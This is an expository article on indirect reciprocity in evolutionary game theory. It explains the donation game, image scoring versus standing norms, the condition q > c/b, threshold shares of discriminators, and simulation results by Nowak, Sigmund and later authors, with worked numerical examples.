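# Indirect reciprocity and the evolutionary stability of cooperation against defectors

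## The helping game, reputations and evolutionary stability

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others. The return need not come from the recipient, because third parties who saw the good deed or heard about it can provide it. Biologists, economists and mathematicians study indirect reciprocity because it may explain costly favours to strangers whom the helper will probably never see again. Two better-known theories don't cover such favours. Kin selection explains help between relatives, who share genes, and direct reciprocity explains help between people who meet repeatedly and can respond in kind.

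Such help is hard to explain because the helper gives something up, while natural selection favours whoever ends up with more. A theory of indirect reciprocity therefore has to show that people who help based on reputation do better than selfish individuals who appear among them. Researchers study this with evolutionary game theory, in which behaviours are modelled as strategies and the more successful ones spread.

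### The donation game

Most of the theory rests on one simple game. One player, the donor, chooses whether to pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a benefit b, with b larger than c. The recipient makes no decision. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything.

Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, and that everyone in a large population acts once as donor and once as recipient, with different partners. If a share x of them help, each person receives 5x on average, whether or not they help, because their donor knows nothing about them. Helpers also lose 1 by helping.

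| Share of the population that helps | Helper's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Half | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Almost no one | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A defector, a player who never helps, earns 1 more than a helper in every row, yet each player earns 4 in a population of helpers and nothing in a population of defectors. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, class the donation game as a type of prisoner's dilemma, the standard model in which two people would both gain from cooperating but each gains more by defecting.

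### Evolutionary stability

Whether a strategy lasts depends on how it fares against rare newcomers. The resident strategy is the one nearly everyone uses. A mutant strategy is one a rare few use, because of a genetic change or because they try something new. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once nearly everyone uses it, earns more than any rare mutant. Game theorists call such a strategy a strict best reply to itself, meaning that no other strategy does as well in a population of residents.

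The biologist John Maynard Smith, who developed the concept of evolutionary stability, used a slightly looser definition. It also allows a mutant to do as well against residents as they do against each other, so long as residents do better than the mutant against mutants. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, use the strict definition, which rules out such ties. The choice matters in this field because a mutant that ties with the residents can still spread by chance.

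In the one-shot donation game, a lone defector among helpers gets 5 while the helpers get 4, so universal helping is not evolutionarily stable. Universal defection is stable because a lone helper gets −1 while the defectors get 0.

An ESS concerns a population with only a few mutants in it. To follow a population in which several strategies are common, theorists use the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

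Here x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, f is that strategy's average payoff, and F is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less, and the change is faster the more people already use it. For the helpers above, f = 5x − 1 and F = 4x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture of helpers and defectors. The average payoff therefore falls from 4 towards 0, and no individual ever gains by switching back to helping.

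*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) used this equation to track strategies from one generation to the next. The equation can also describe people copying their more successful neighbours, which is a more natural interpretation for human customs.

### Loops of helping and the turn to reputation

Helpers lose because they and defectors are equally likely to receive the benefit of 5. For helping to survive, helpers must receive help more often than defectors do. Direct reciprocity achieves this when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can withhold help from a partner who withheld it before. Among strangers, some other mechanism must direct help towards helpers.

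Robert Trivers, the biologist whose 1971 paper founded the study of direct reciprocity, also considered reciprocity that involves third parties. Nowak and Sigmund quote a passage in which he imagined people who receive help and then help someone who had no part in the first exchange. In a 1985 book he described the case that matters more here, in which third parties reward the helper, and he speculated that a sense of justice might evolve in such a system. The first kind of help is easy to observe, for example when people hold doors open for the next person, but it has proved harder to explain because nothing in it directs benefits back to those who help.

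In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden modelled players with a good standing that they could lose by failing to help others in good standing. A year later the zoologist Richard Alexander published *The Biology of Moral Systems*, which put reputation at the centre of an account of human morality. Alexander (1985), in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, dates his definition of indirect reciprocity to 1977 and 1979 and describes indirect reciprocity as what follows when direct reciprocity occurs "in the presence of an interested audience". In his view moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, in which members of a group keep assessing each other as possible partners. He also expected that if a good reputation brought rewards, people would try to look more generous than they were, and observers would get better at catching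 them.

*The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) separates two mechanisms that Alexander had in mind. One is a loop in which A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such loops in 1989 and found them fragile, because cooperation needed loops that were small, closed and long-lasting.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger loops because a loop works only while every member keeps helping. If each member does so with probability 0.95, a three-member loop holds about 86 per cent of the time and a ten-member loop about 60 per cent. Punishment is also less direct in larger loops. When C stops helping A in a three-member loop, A can respond within the loop only by refusing to help B, who did nothing wrong. C feels the consequence only when B then refuses to help C, and in a longer loop the refusal has to pass through everyone in between.

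Alexander's other mechanism uses an observer. A helps B; C sees this and later helps A; A then helps C. The last step is direct reciprocity, with C using A's record to pick a reliable partner. In 1992, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin built a strategy called Observer Tit for Tat on this idea. Tit for Tat helps at first and then copies the partner's last move. Observer Tit for Tat differs only at the first meeting, where it refuses to help anyone who has just refused a third party.

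In the models of the late 1990s, A helps B, and C, who saw it, helps A even though A and C will never meet again. C has a reason to help because D may be watching. Sigmund calls this a vicarious return, in which C returns A's help in B's place.

Reputation makes a person's past conduct known to whoever meets them next, so help does not have to return through a closed loop. Any observer can reward A for helping B, so the system survives even if B turns out to be selfish or disappears. Those who know that C is a defector can also withhold help from C directly.

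Indirect reciprocity requires information about other people's reputations. Sigmund repeats a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity takes a face and indirect reciprocity takes a name. People cannot watch everyone, so they need gossip, and Nowak and Sigmund thought that language must have helped this kind of cooperation. In their model, the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's reputation has to exceed c/b, which is one in five when b = 5 and c = 1.

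### Three strategies

Reputation allows a third kind of player besides the defector, who never helps, and the unconditional cooperator, who always does. This player, the discriminator, helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations represent all three strategies as thresholds for the recipient's image score. Each player's score lies between −5 and +5, rising by one when the player helps and falling by one when the player refuses. A player helps only if the recipient's score is at least the player's threshold, so a player with a threshold of −5 helps everyone, one with a threshold of +6 helps no one, and one with a threshold of 0 helps anyone whose score is not negative.

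Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation, and each player acts once as donor and once as recipient in every round, always with new partners. Reputations are common knowledge and change at the end of each round. A lone defector among discriminators earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A resident discriminator earns 4 in every round, so it is ahead by 8 to 5 after two rounds, and its lead grows by 4 with each further round.

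Unconditional cooperators, by contrast, give the defector 5 every time. They cannot keep defectors out alone, but they can do well among discriminators, who refuse to help defectors.

### How a community judges

The calculation did not include how refusing to help the defector in round two affects the residents' own reputations. Theorists therefore describe the discriminator's behaviour as one part of a social norm. The norm consists of an action rule, which specifies whom to help, and an assessment rule, which specifies how an action changes the donor's reputation. In the usual models, reputations are either good or bad.

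Norms differ in how much information an observer uses to judge a donor. Under a first-order norm, the observer judges only the donor's action. The simplest example is two-valued image scoring, under which helping is always good and refusing is always bad. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) defines a second-order norm as one under which the observer also uses the recipient's reputation. Refusing to help a known defector can then be judged differently from refusing to help someone with a good reputation. A third-order norm adds the donor's own previous reputation. Under one such norm, a donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps their previous reputation, whether good or bad.

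Each extra item of information multiplies the possible rules:

| Order of norm | What the observer uses | Possible assessment rules |
|---|---|---|
| First | The donor's action | 4 |
| Second | The action and the recipient's reputation | 16 |
| Third | The action, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own | 256 |

These totals count only deterministic rules, which always assign the same reputation in the same circumstances. Glynatsi and colleagues also allow rules that assign a good reputation with some probability, which makes the number of possible rules infinite.

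A player and a recipient each have one of two reputations, which makes four possible situations. Glynatsi and colleagues count a norm as an ESS if its action rule is strictly the best choice in all four. Helping is the best choice when the reputation it earns brings in more over time than the help costs.

Universal defection is also evolutionarily stable under any assessment rule. If nobody acts on reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit, so no one gains by helping others. Indirect reciprocity can therefore make cooperation stable, but it does not make defection unstable, and which one prevails can depend on the population's initial mix of strategies.

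### Who holds the opinion

Under public assessment, everyone agrees on each person's reputation, as if a single trusted observer announced it, so a population of 100 has 100 reputations. Under private assessment, each person forms their own opinion of everyone, including themselves, so the same population has 10,000. Le and Baek use private assessment, as did Nowak and Sigmund in one of their simulations, where only the recipient and a few onlookers learned what a donor had done.

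With public assessment, a mutant may act differently from the residents but cannot change how the community judges, so Glynatsi and colleagues need to test a norm only against other action rules. With private assessment, a mutant may also judge differently, and observers who share a norm can still disagree about a donor because they may disagree about the recipient.

### Three ways to go wrong

An execution error, with rate μe, occurs when a donor intends to help but fails, perhaps for lack of resources. Glynatsi and colleagues assume that this error affects only intended help, whereas Le and Baek also let a donor help by mistake. A perception error, with rate ε, occurs when an observer sees the action wrongly. Glynatsi and colleagues focus on refusals that observers mistake for help, since defectors have a motive to disguise what they did, much as Alexander expected. An assessment error,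 with rate μ, occurs when an observer sees the action correctly but assigns the wrong reputation. If μ is 0.05, a donor who has earned a good reputation gets a bad one 5 per cent of the time.

Perception and assessment errors often have the same effect, but Le and Baek describe a case where their effects differ. If an observer thinks well of everybody regardless of conduct, mistaking a refusal for help does not change the observer's opinion, but an assessment error still produces a bad one.

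Without errors, much of a norm would go untested in these models. If every resident is a discriminator, starts with a good reputation and never makes a mistake, no resident ever has a bad reputation, and the rules for dealing with bad people apply only to the occasional mutant. Once errors occur, well-meaning residents get bad reputations too. The norm then determines whether they can regain a good reputation, and whether people who refuse to help them in the meantime lose theirs.

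## The condition under which discriminating helpers resist defectors

The example in which discriminators beat a lone defector after two rounds assumed that everyone knew everyone else's reputation. In most communities, a donor will sometimes know nothing about the person who needs help, and a defector can benefit from such donors. In 1998 Nowak and Sigmund worked out how much donors need to know, and how many rounds people need to play, for discriminators to keep defectors out.

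### The model

Nowak and Sigmund considered just discriminators and defectors under two-valued image scoring, where a player's reputation depends only on their last act as a donor. All players start with a good reputation, and nobody makes mistakes.

In each round the whole population pairs up at random, always with new partners, and chance decides which member of each pair is the donor. Each player is therefore the donor in about half of the rounds. After each round, another follows with probability ω, so a generation lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or five rounds when ω = 0.8. Players then leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff.

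A discriminator knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes that the recipient is good and helps. Nowak and Sigmund justified this rule by comparing discriminators who trusted strangers more with those who trusted them less, in a version of the game where nobody has a record in the first round. The more trusting ones lose c more often in that round, but more of them then have a good reputation in the second round and receive b from other discriminators. Greater trust is an advantage as long as discriminators make up more than c/b of the population. They need at least that share to beat defectors anyway, so selection should favour ever more trusting discriminators wherever indirect reciprocity works.

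### One round at a time

In this example, 800 of 1,000 players are discriminators and 200 are defectors, with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5. The figures below are averages.

In the first round 500 players are donors, 400 of them discriminators and 100 defectors. Everyone has a good reputation, so all 400 discriminators help. The 100 defectors refuse and get a bad reputation. The other 100 defectors are recipients, so they keep their good reputation.

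In the second round, 400 of the donors are again discriminators. One recipient in ten is now bad, and a donor knows the recipient's reputation half of the time, so 20 discriminators refuse and 380 help. The 20 who refused become bad, because under image scoring refusing anyone, even a bad recipient, makes a donor bad. Of the 100 defectors who still looked good, 50 are donors this round, and they become bad too. At the end of the round 830 players are good, of whom 780 are discriminators and 50 are defectors.

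| Round | Share of players with a good reputation at the start | Discriminator's average payoff | Defector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 83% | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 78% | 1.50 | 1.13 |

Defectors do better in the first round because nobody can tell them apart from anyone else. Their payoff per round then falls towards 1, which is what they get from uninformed donors alone. Defectors still lead in total payoff after three rounds, by about 4.8 to 4.5, but discriminators lead after four, by about 6.0 to 5.9.

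If the game went on for a long time, about one discriminator in six would have a bad reputation at any moment, because they had recently refused to help someone they knew to be bad.

### Deriving the two conditions

To get lifetime payoffs, Nowak and Sigmund added up the rounds, weighting each by the probability that the game lasts that long. If Di is a discriminator's total, De is a defector's, and x is the share of discriminators in the population, then

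2(Di − De) = (1 − q)(bqx − c) / [(1 − ω)(1 − qx)] + 2q{ (b − c)(1 − x) / [(1 − qx)(2 − ω − ωqx)] − b/(2 − ω) }

The 2 on the left appears because each player is a donor half of the time and a recipient the other half.

Evolutionary stability concerns a population in which nearly everyone is a discriminator, so set x = 1. Most of the formula cancels, leaving

2(Di − De) = (bq − c)/(1 − ω) − 2bq/(2 − ω)

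Suppose that all donors know of the defector's refusals except the uninformed, who make up a share 1 − q. In each round, a resident discriminator gives up c and receives b, for a net gain of b − c. The defector gives up nothing and receives b only from uninformed donors, for an average of b(1 − q). The resident is therefore ahead by b − c − b(1 − q) = bq − c per round. Multiplying this by the mean number of rounds, 1/(1 − ω), gives the first term.

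The second term corrects for the time before the defector is exposed. A defector has a good reputation until its first turn as a donor, for an average of 2/(2 − ω) rounds. In those rounds informed donors help it too, which is worth an extra bq each time.

Discriminators can resist defectors only if the whole expression is positive. The second term always counts against them, so bq − c has to be positive, which gives

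q > c/b

If q is below c/b, defectors do better in every round, however long the game lasts. If q is above c/b, discriminators gain in each round after the defector's exposure, but the game has to last long enough for these gains to make up for the early losses. Write R for the mean number of rounds, 1/(1 − ω). Then 2/(2 − ω) equals 2R/(R + 1), and the requirement becomes

(bq − c)R > 2bqR/(R + 1)

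Dividing by R and multiplying by R + 1 gives (bq − c)(R + 1) > 2bq, and therefore

R > (bq + c)/(bq − c)

Nowak and Sigmund's simulations used b = 1 and c = 0.1. With these values, if everyone knows every reputation (q = 1), the minimum number of rounds is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, it is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3.

An average of 1.2 rounds can be enough for reputation to matter, even though most generations would end after a single round, because a helper gives up only 0.1 to provide a benefit of 1. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of getting help in return is just over one in ten.

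*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the rule for indirect reciprocity as just q > c/b. People usually quote this version, partly because it resembles Hamilton's rule for help between relatives. This condition is necessary, but it is sufficient against defectors only when people play for many rounds. When q is only slightly above c/b, the number of rounds needed can be very large.

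### How many discriminators it takes

So far nearly everyone has been a discriminator. At the other extreme, a few discriminators live among defectors. Setting x = 0 in the full formula gives

2(Di − De) = −(1 − q)c/(1 − ω) − 2qc/(2 − ω)

Both terms are negative for any values of q and ω. A lone discriminator helps strangers and defectors who have not yet had a chance to refuse, and nobody helps in return. With b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and an average of five rounds, the discriminator's total payoff is about 1.7 lower than a defector's. Universal defection therefore remains stable even when both conditions for the stability of discriminators hold.

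Between these extremes, the two strategies do equally well at a share of discriminators that Nowak and Sigmund call x_min. Below x_min defectors earn more and, under the replicator equation, the population evolves to universal defection, while above it discriminators earn more and defectors disappear. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe this system as bistable, meaning either strategy can take over depending on the initial mix.

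One can find x_min by asking what a single act of help is worth. Helping costs c and gives the donor a good reputation until their next turn as donor. How often will they be a recipient before then? The game continues with probability ω, and they are then a recipient half of the time, after which the same question arises again. The expected number is ω/(2 − ω), or (R − 1)/(R + 1) in terms of the mean number of rounds. Each time, a good reputation earns them an extra b if the donor is a discriminator who knows their reputation, which has probability qx. Helping therefore pays if

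bqx(R − 1)/(R + 1) > c

and solving for x gives

x_min = (c/bq) × (R + 1)/(R − 1)

The condition x_min < 1 gives the same minimum number of rounds as before. The next table shows both quantities for b = 5 and c = 1.

| Probability q of knowing a reputation | Minimum average number of rounds | Share of discriminators needed if there are 10 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 49% |
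| 0.25 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.21 | 41 | No share is enough |

At q = 0.25 discriminators meet both conditions and are evolutionarily stable, but they resist defectors only when defectors are very rare. If a little over 2 per cent of the population switched to defecting, defectors would take over.

The threshold also depends on the structure and number of rounds. Nowak and Sigmund analysed a game with full knowledge and a fixed number of rounds, in which every player acts once in each role per round. With two rounds, the threshold is c/(b − c), or 25 per cent for b = 5 and c = 1. It falls towards c/b, or 20 per cent, as the number of rounds grows.

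Neither version explains how the first discriminators become common enough, because selection works against them until they reach x_min. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that chance fluctuations may carry them past it. This is more plausible when x_min is small, which requires that the helper lose little relative to what the recipient gains and that most people's reputations be widely known.

### What donors need to know

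The requirement q > c/b also follows from much simpler models. The model in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) has no rounds or records. Cooperators recognise a defector with probability q and refuse to help, and otherwise they help. A defector among cooperators then gets b(1 − q) and the cooperators get b − c, so cooperators do better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

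The simple model leaves out two disadvantages that discriminators face in the 1998 model. Defectors never look good, so there is no minimum number of rounds, and cooperators lose nothing by refusing to help a defector. The second difference considerably lowers the share of the population that cooperators need to win. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, they need more than 25 per cent in the simple model, while discriminators in the 1998 model need more than 40 per cent, even if the game goes on almost for ever.

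People may also learn from their own payoffs instead of inheriting a strategy or copying others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied players who use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that have paid off become more likely. Their players also treat strangers as good. Under image scoring, discriminating is stable if and only if

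γq > c/b

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a learner puts on the next round's payoff relative to the present one. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, donors must know at least 22 per cent of reputations rather than 20. The weight γ does much the same work as (R − 1)/(R + 1) in the 1998 model, since in both cases a reputation is worth less if the future counts for less.

In Geng and colleagues' simulation, players who began by refusing everyone learned to discriminate, which is a more hopeful result than the 1998 model allows. But the learners had an easier task, because they always refused bad recipients and had to learn only whether to help good ones. The result therefore covers only the contest between discriminating and defecting.

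The meaning of q matters as much as its size. A donor may lack information because the recipient's reputation is unavailable, or because nobody saw what the recipient did last time. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* models these cases separately, assuming public assessment and norms that excuse refusing to help a bad recipient.

If reputations are sometimes unavailable, cooperation requires qb > c, as in the 1998 model. Donors must also help people of unknown reputation, and observers must think well of donors who do so, which fits the finding that selection favours trusting discriminators.

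The condition for stability does not change if observers sometimes miss a donor's action and leave the old reputation in place, because this has two effects that cancel exactly. If observers see only one action in four, for example, a refusal is a quarter as likely to give the donor a bad reputation, but a bad reputation lasts four times as long on average.

The cancellation depends on people playing long enough for a lasting bad reputation to affect them. In a short game, something like the minimum number of rounds would apply again. The cancellation also fails under private assessment, because observers who see different actions form different opinions.

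When reputations are often unavailable, punishment can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Suppose that donors who meet a bad recipient give up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β, instead of just refusing to help. A bad reputation then lowers its owner's payoff by b + β, and cooperation can be stable if q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With b = 5, c = 1, β = 4 and α = 0.5, donors need to know more than one reputation in nine, instead of more than one in five. In this model punishment barely lowers the community's total payoff, because nearly everyone is good and donors rarely have to punish.

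### The simulations

The formulas cover two strategies and two reputations in a very large population. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated smaller populations with the full range of image scores and thresholds. In one run, 100 players started with image scores of 0 and randomly chosen thresholds. The computer drew 125 donor-recipient pairs in each generation, so each player took part in 2.5 interactions on average. The benefit was 1 and the cost 0.1. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring always inherited their parent's threshold.

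After 10 generations, thresholds of −1, 0, +2 and +5 had become more common. After 20 generations, most players had thresholds of −4, −1 or 0, so the players who helped almost no one were disappearing. By generation 150 nearly everyone had a threshold of 0, and by generation 166 everyone did.

A player with a threshold of 0 helps newcomers, who have not yet acted, but not a player whose only act so far was a refusal. This is the strictest threshold that still lets players help newcomers. The result agrees with the formula, since 2.5 interactions are well above the minimum of 1.2 rounds. However, it comes from a single run, and without mutation a population that has settled on one strategy stays there. Nowak and Sigmund report that runs can also end in defection, and that cooperation wins more often when there are more interactions per generation.

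In simulations with mutation, cooperation became established with only about two interactions per player per lifetime. With two interactions, a defector can suffer for refusing only if it is the donor first and the recipient second, which has a probability of one in four. That probability was high enough because the benefit was ten times the cost.

Another set of simulations used private assessment, with an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers for each interaction. Anyone without information about a player gave them the benefit of the doubt, a score of 0. Each generation had ten interactions per group member, and one offspring in a thousand got a random threshold. Nowak and Sigmund followed the population for ten million generations and measured how common the cooperative strategies were, those with a threshold of 0 or less.

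| Group size | Average share of cooperative strategies |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 50 | 47% |
| 100 | 18% |

According to Nowak and Sigmund, the decline occurs because a smaller fraction of a large group sees any one interaction. Each player was a donor about ten times per generation. Another member would see five or six of those actions in a group of 20, but only about one in a group of 100.

Even so, having too little information to satisfy q > c/b can't be the whole explanation. By a rough estimate, donors in the group of 100 had seen the recipient act at least once in more than a third of their meetings, while c/b was only one in ten. Discriminators could therefore have resisted defectors once discriminators were common.

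The harder part for discriminators was probably becoming common in the first place. The formula for x_min is only a rough guide to a simulation with eleven possible scores, but it suggests that they needed about 3 players in the group of 20 and nearly 30 in the group of 100. Chance can produce 3 discriminators among 20 players fairly easily, and Nowak and Sigmund note that chance has strong effects in populations of 50 to 100. It would rarely produce 30 at once while selection acted against them. Large groups would then spend longer in defection each time cooperation broke down. This happened repeatedly because mutation kept reintroducing unconditional cooperators, whom defectors could exploit.

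## Why judging by actions alone is not stable

The conditions so far cover a contest between discriminators and defectors. Real populations may also contain unconditional cooperators, who make cooperation unstable under image scoring. Once the defectors have gone, and as long as nobody makes mistakes, everyone has a good reputation. Discriminators then help everyone, just as unconditional cooperators do, so the two earn the same. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become more common by chance, a process called neutral drift. When too few discriminators remain, defectors lose very little from a bad reputation and can invade.

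Nowak and Sigmund saw this cycle in a simulation of 100 players with a mutation in one birth in a thousand. Players with thresholds of 0 or −1 kept cooperation going for long periods. Players with thresholds of −4 or −5, who help almost anyone, gradually drifted in among them. Defectors then took over, until strict discriminators displaced them and the cycle began again. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional cooperators.

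### How far discriminators can fall

Adding unconditional cooperators to Nowak and Sigmund's game with full knowledge and a fixed number of rounds shows how the instability begins. Suppose the game has two rounds. Discriminators help everyone in the first round. In the second, they refuse anyone who refused in the first.

Let x be the share of discriminators and y the share of defectors, with unconditional cooperators making up the rest. All players receive equally much in round one. In round two, defectors lose the help of discriminators, which is worth bx on average, while unconditional cooperators have paid c twice. Discriminators do as well as unconditional cooperators, except that they save c whenever their second recipient is a defector. Compared with a defector,

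an unconditional cooperator earns bx − 2c more, and

a discriminator earns bx − 2c + cy more.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the first expression is positive when x is above 2c/b = 0.4. If a few defectors appear in such a population, they earn less than everyone else and disappear at once.

If x is below 0.4, a few defectors earn more than everyone else and spread. But their spread changes the population around them. Putting the payoffs into the replicator equation gives the change in the share of discriminators:

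dx/dt = xy[(b − c)x − c]

Whenever x is above c/(b − c), or 0.25 in the example, discriminators become more common as long as any defectors are present. Defectors grow mainly at the expense of unconditional cooperators, who earn the least of the three. Once discriminators pass 40 per cent, defectors earn less than both other types and die out. If x starts below 0.25, discriminators decline as well and defectors take over the whole population. (Nowak and Sigmund print this lower threshold as b/(b − c) in one place. That must be a slip, because b/(b − c) is greater than 1.)

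The next table follows a very small invasion from three starting points between the thresholds.

| Share of discriminators when defectors appear | Highest share that defectors reach | Share of discriminators after defectors have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3% | 47% |
| 30% | 19% | 60% |
| 26% | 52% | 87% |

The last column comes from a quantity that stays constant throughout the invasion, which implies that 1/x before and 1/x after add up to b/c. The closer the population was to the lower threshold before the invasion, the more discriminators it has afterwards.

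Nowak and Sigmund call these invasions Pyrrhic victories. Defectors have a better chance of winning if they appear rarely, because the share of discriminators must first drift from 40 per cent to below 25 per cent while no defectors are around. If some appear when the share has reached 30 per cent, they send it back to 60 per cent and the drift has to start again, so frequent invasion attempts protect cooperation.

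How frequent they need to be depends on population size. By a rough estimate, chance moves the share of discriminators by about 5 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, so crossing the gap takes about ten generations. In a population of 10,000, it takes about a thousand.

This protection is strongest in very short games. The gap between the thresholds is 15 points with two rounds, 5 points with five and about 2 points with ten. If the game instead continues after each round with a fixed probability ω, Nowak and Sigmund find a single threshold at c/(ωb), so there is no gap. Defectors win once the share of discriminators drifts below that threshold.

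### Discriminating against one's own interest

The two-round game makes discriminators look more successful than they would be in a longer game, because refusing to help in the last round can't lose them any later help. With a third round, discriminators earn y(2c + cx − bx) more than unconditional cooperators, which is y(2 − 4x) in the example. This is negative if more than half of the population discriminates, so discriminators then lose by refusing defectors.

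Judging by actions alone is unstable because image scoring counts a refusal against the donor whoever the recipient is. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds on average, everyone knows every reputation, and nearly everyone discriminates. By the calculation that gave x_min, helping then lowers the donor's payoff by 1 but brings about 4.1 in later help. A discriminator who refuses a defector therefore saves 1 but loses about 4.1.

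Under any norm that judges by the action alone, the return on helping doesn't depend on who receives the help. A player who cares only about their own payoff should therefore help everyone if the return exceeds c and nobody if it is lower, so discriminating is never strictly the best choice.

In 2001 the biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein used this to criticize image scoring. Under image scoring, a player's own score is what matters to them, so Leimar and Hammerstein asked what would happen if a mutant looked at nothing else. Suppose all residents use the full range of scores and help anyone with a score of at least 0, while the mutant helps only when its own score is 0, whoever the recipient is. The mutant's score alternates between 0 and 1, so every resident helps it, but it gives help only half of the time. With b = 5 and c = 1, it earns 4.5 per round and the residents earn 4,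 so it can invade.

Nowak and Sigmund had already let players consider their own score as well as the recipient's. In one simulation, players helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was low enough. The most common strategy was to help recipients with a score of at least 0 when the player's own score was below 1, which combines the mutant's rule with discrimination. Donors helped in 55 per cent of interactions. When players could consider only their own score, they helped in less than 0.1 per cent. These players do well among discriminators, but a good score has no benefit when nobody discriminates.

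Leimar and Hammerstein also questioned why image scoring had done so well in the original simulations. Those simulations followed one small isolated group, where chance can outweigh selection. Leimar and Hammerstein simulated many groups with some gene flow, so some individuals' descendants ended up in other groups and the whole population behaved more like a single large one. Help became rarer as gene flow increased. They concluded that image scoring succeeds only if chance effects are very strong or helping reduces the helper's payoff very little.

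### What mistakes do

Without mistakes, discriminators never have to refuse one another, so the damage from refusing is easy to overlook. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) added execution errors in *A tale of two defectors* and found that image scoring could then no longer support indirect reciprocity.

If 5 per cent of intended help fails, a population of discriminators who know every reputation eventually stops helping altogether. A donor who meets a bad recipient refuses and becomes bad too, so each bad reputation produces one new one per round on average. Errors add more, and nothing offsets them. The share of players with a good reputation therefore falls by 5 per cent of its current value each round, and is below half after 14 rounds. Some ignorance limits the damage, because donors who don't know the recipient's reputation help and regain their own good reputation. If donors know 80 per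 cent of reputations, about 79 per cent of players are good in the long run.

Unconditional cooperators do better in such a population, since they never refuse. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, worked out by how much. In their model players enter and leave the population at different times, and after each round a player has another with probability ω. Let h be the share of players with a good reputation. A discriminator then tries to help in a fraction 1 − q + qh of meetings, whereas an unconditional cooperator always tries. If Co is the unconditional cooperator's payoff, and Di and De are the discriminator's and defector's payoffs as before,

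Di − De = (Co − De)(1 − q + qh)

Every attempt to help has the same expected cost and the same expected return, so the difference between a player's payoff and a defector's is proportional to the number of attempts. If the return exceeds the cost, unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators because they try to help more often. If the return is less than the cost, defectors do better than both.

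The lead of unconditional cooperators over defectors, per round, is

(1 − μe)[ωbq(1 − μe)x − c]

With b = 5, c = 1, ω = 0.9, q = 0.8 and μe = 0.05, in a population of 90 per cent discriminators and 10 per cent unconditional cooperators, an unconditional cooperator earns about 1.97 more per round than a defector would. A discriminator attempts help in 87 per cent of meetings and earns about 1.72 more than a defector would. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators, which no longer need random drift to spread.

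They keep spreading until discriminators make up only c/[ωbq(1 − μe)] of the population, or 29 per cent in the example. At that point all three strategies earn the same, so defectors can enter at no disadvantage. The population can then settle anywhere along a line of mixtures that all have 29 per cent discriminators but different shares of defectors. Random shocks push it along this line. Where defectors are already common, a small drop in the share of discriminators lets defectors take over.

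Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation is stable if observers use standing, and so excuse a refusal when the recipient was in bad standing.

### Attempts to rescue image scoring

Brandt, Nowak and Sigmund continued to defend image scoring, partly because it is so simple. In *The Logic of Reprobation*, Brandt and Sigmund (2004) argued that the comparison between scoring and standing can depend on details of the model such as how long people play. Michael Fishman had found in 2003 that if every player has the same fixed number of rounds, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators can keep defectors out even when help sometimes fails.

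The fixed number of rounds matters because bad reputations accumulate during the game. Discriminators therefore refuse most often near the end, and refusing in the last round can't reduce the help they receive because no rounds follow. This gives them an advantage over unconditional cooperators that they lack when the chance of another round is constant. At the share of discriminators where unconditional cooperators and defectors earn the same, discriminators earn slightly more, so the three strategies no longer tie.

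This defence is weak outside the laboratory because the model depends on everyone starting and stopping together, which Brandt and Sigmund think is unlikely under natural conditions.

They also proposed that people learn more about others as they grow older, and reported that this too can give a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators. An older discriminator knows more bad reputations and so refuses more often. But if the chance of another round is ω at every age, a refusal at 60 saves as much and loses as much expected future help as a refusal at 20, and the tie returns however much players learn. If the chance of another round falls with age, discriminators make most of their refusals when a good reputation will bring little future help, and the mixture can be stable. Since people do die more often in old age, the proposal has some force, but it depends on that rise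 in mortality as much as on players learning more reputations.

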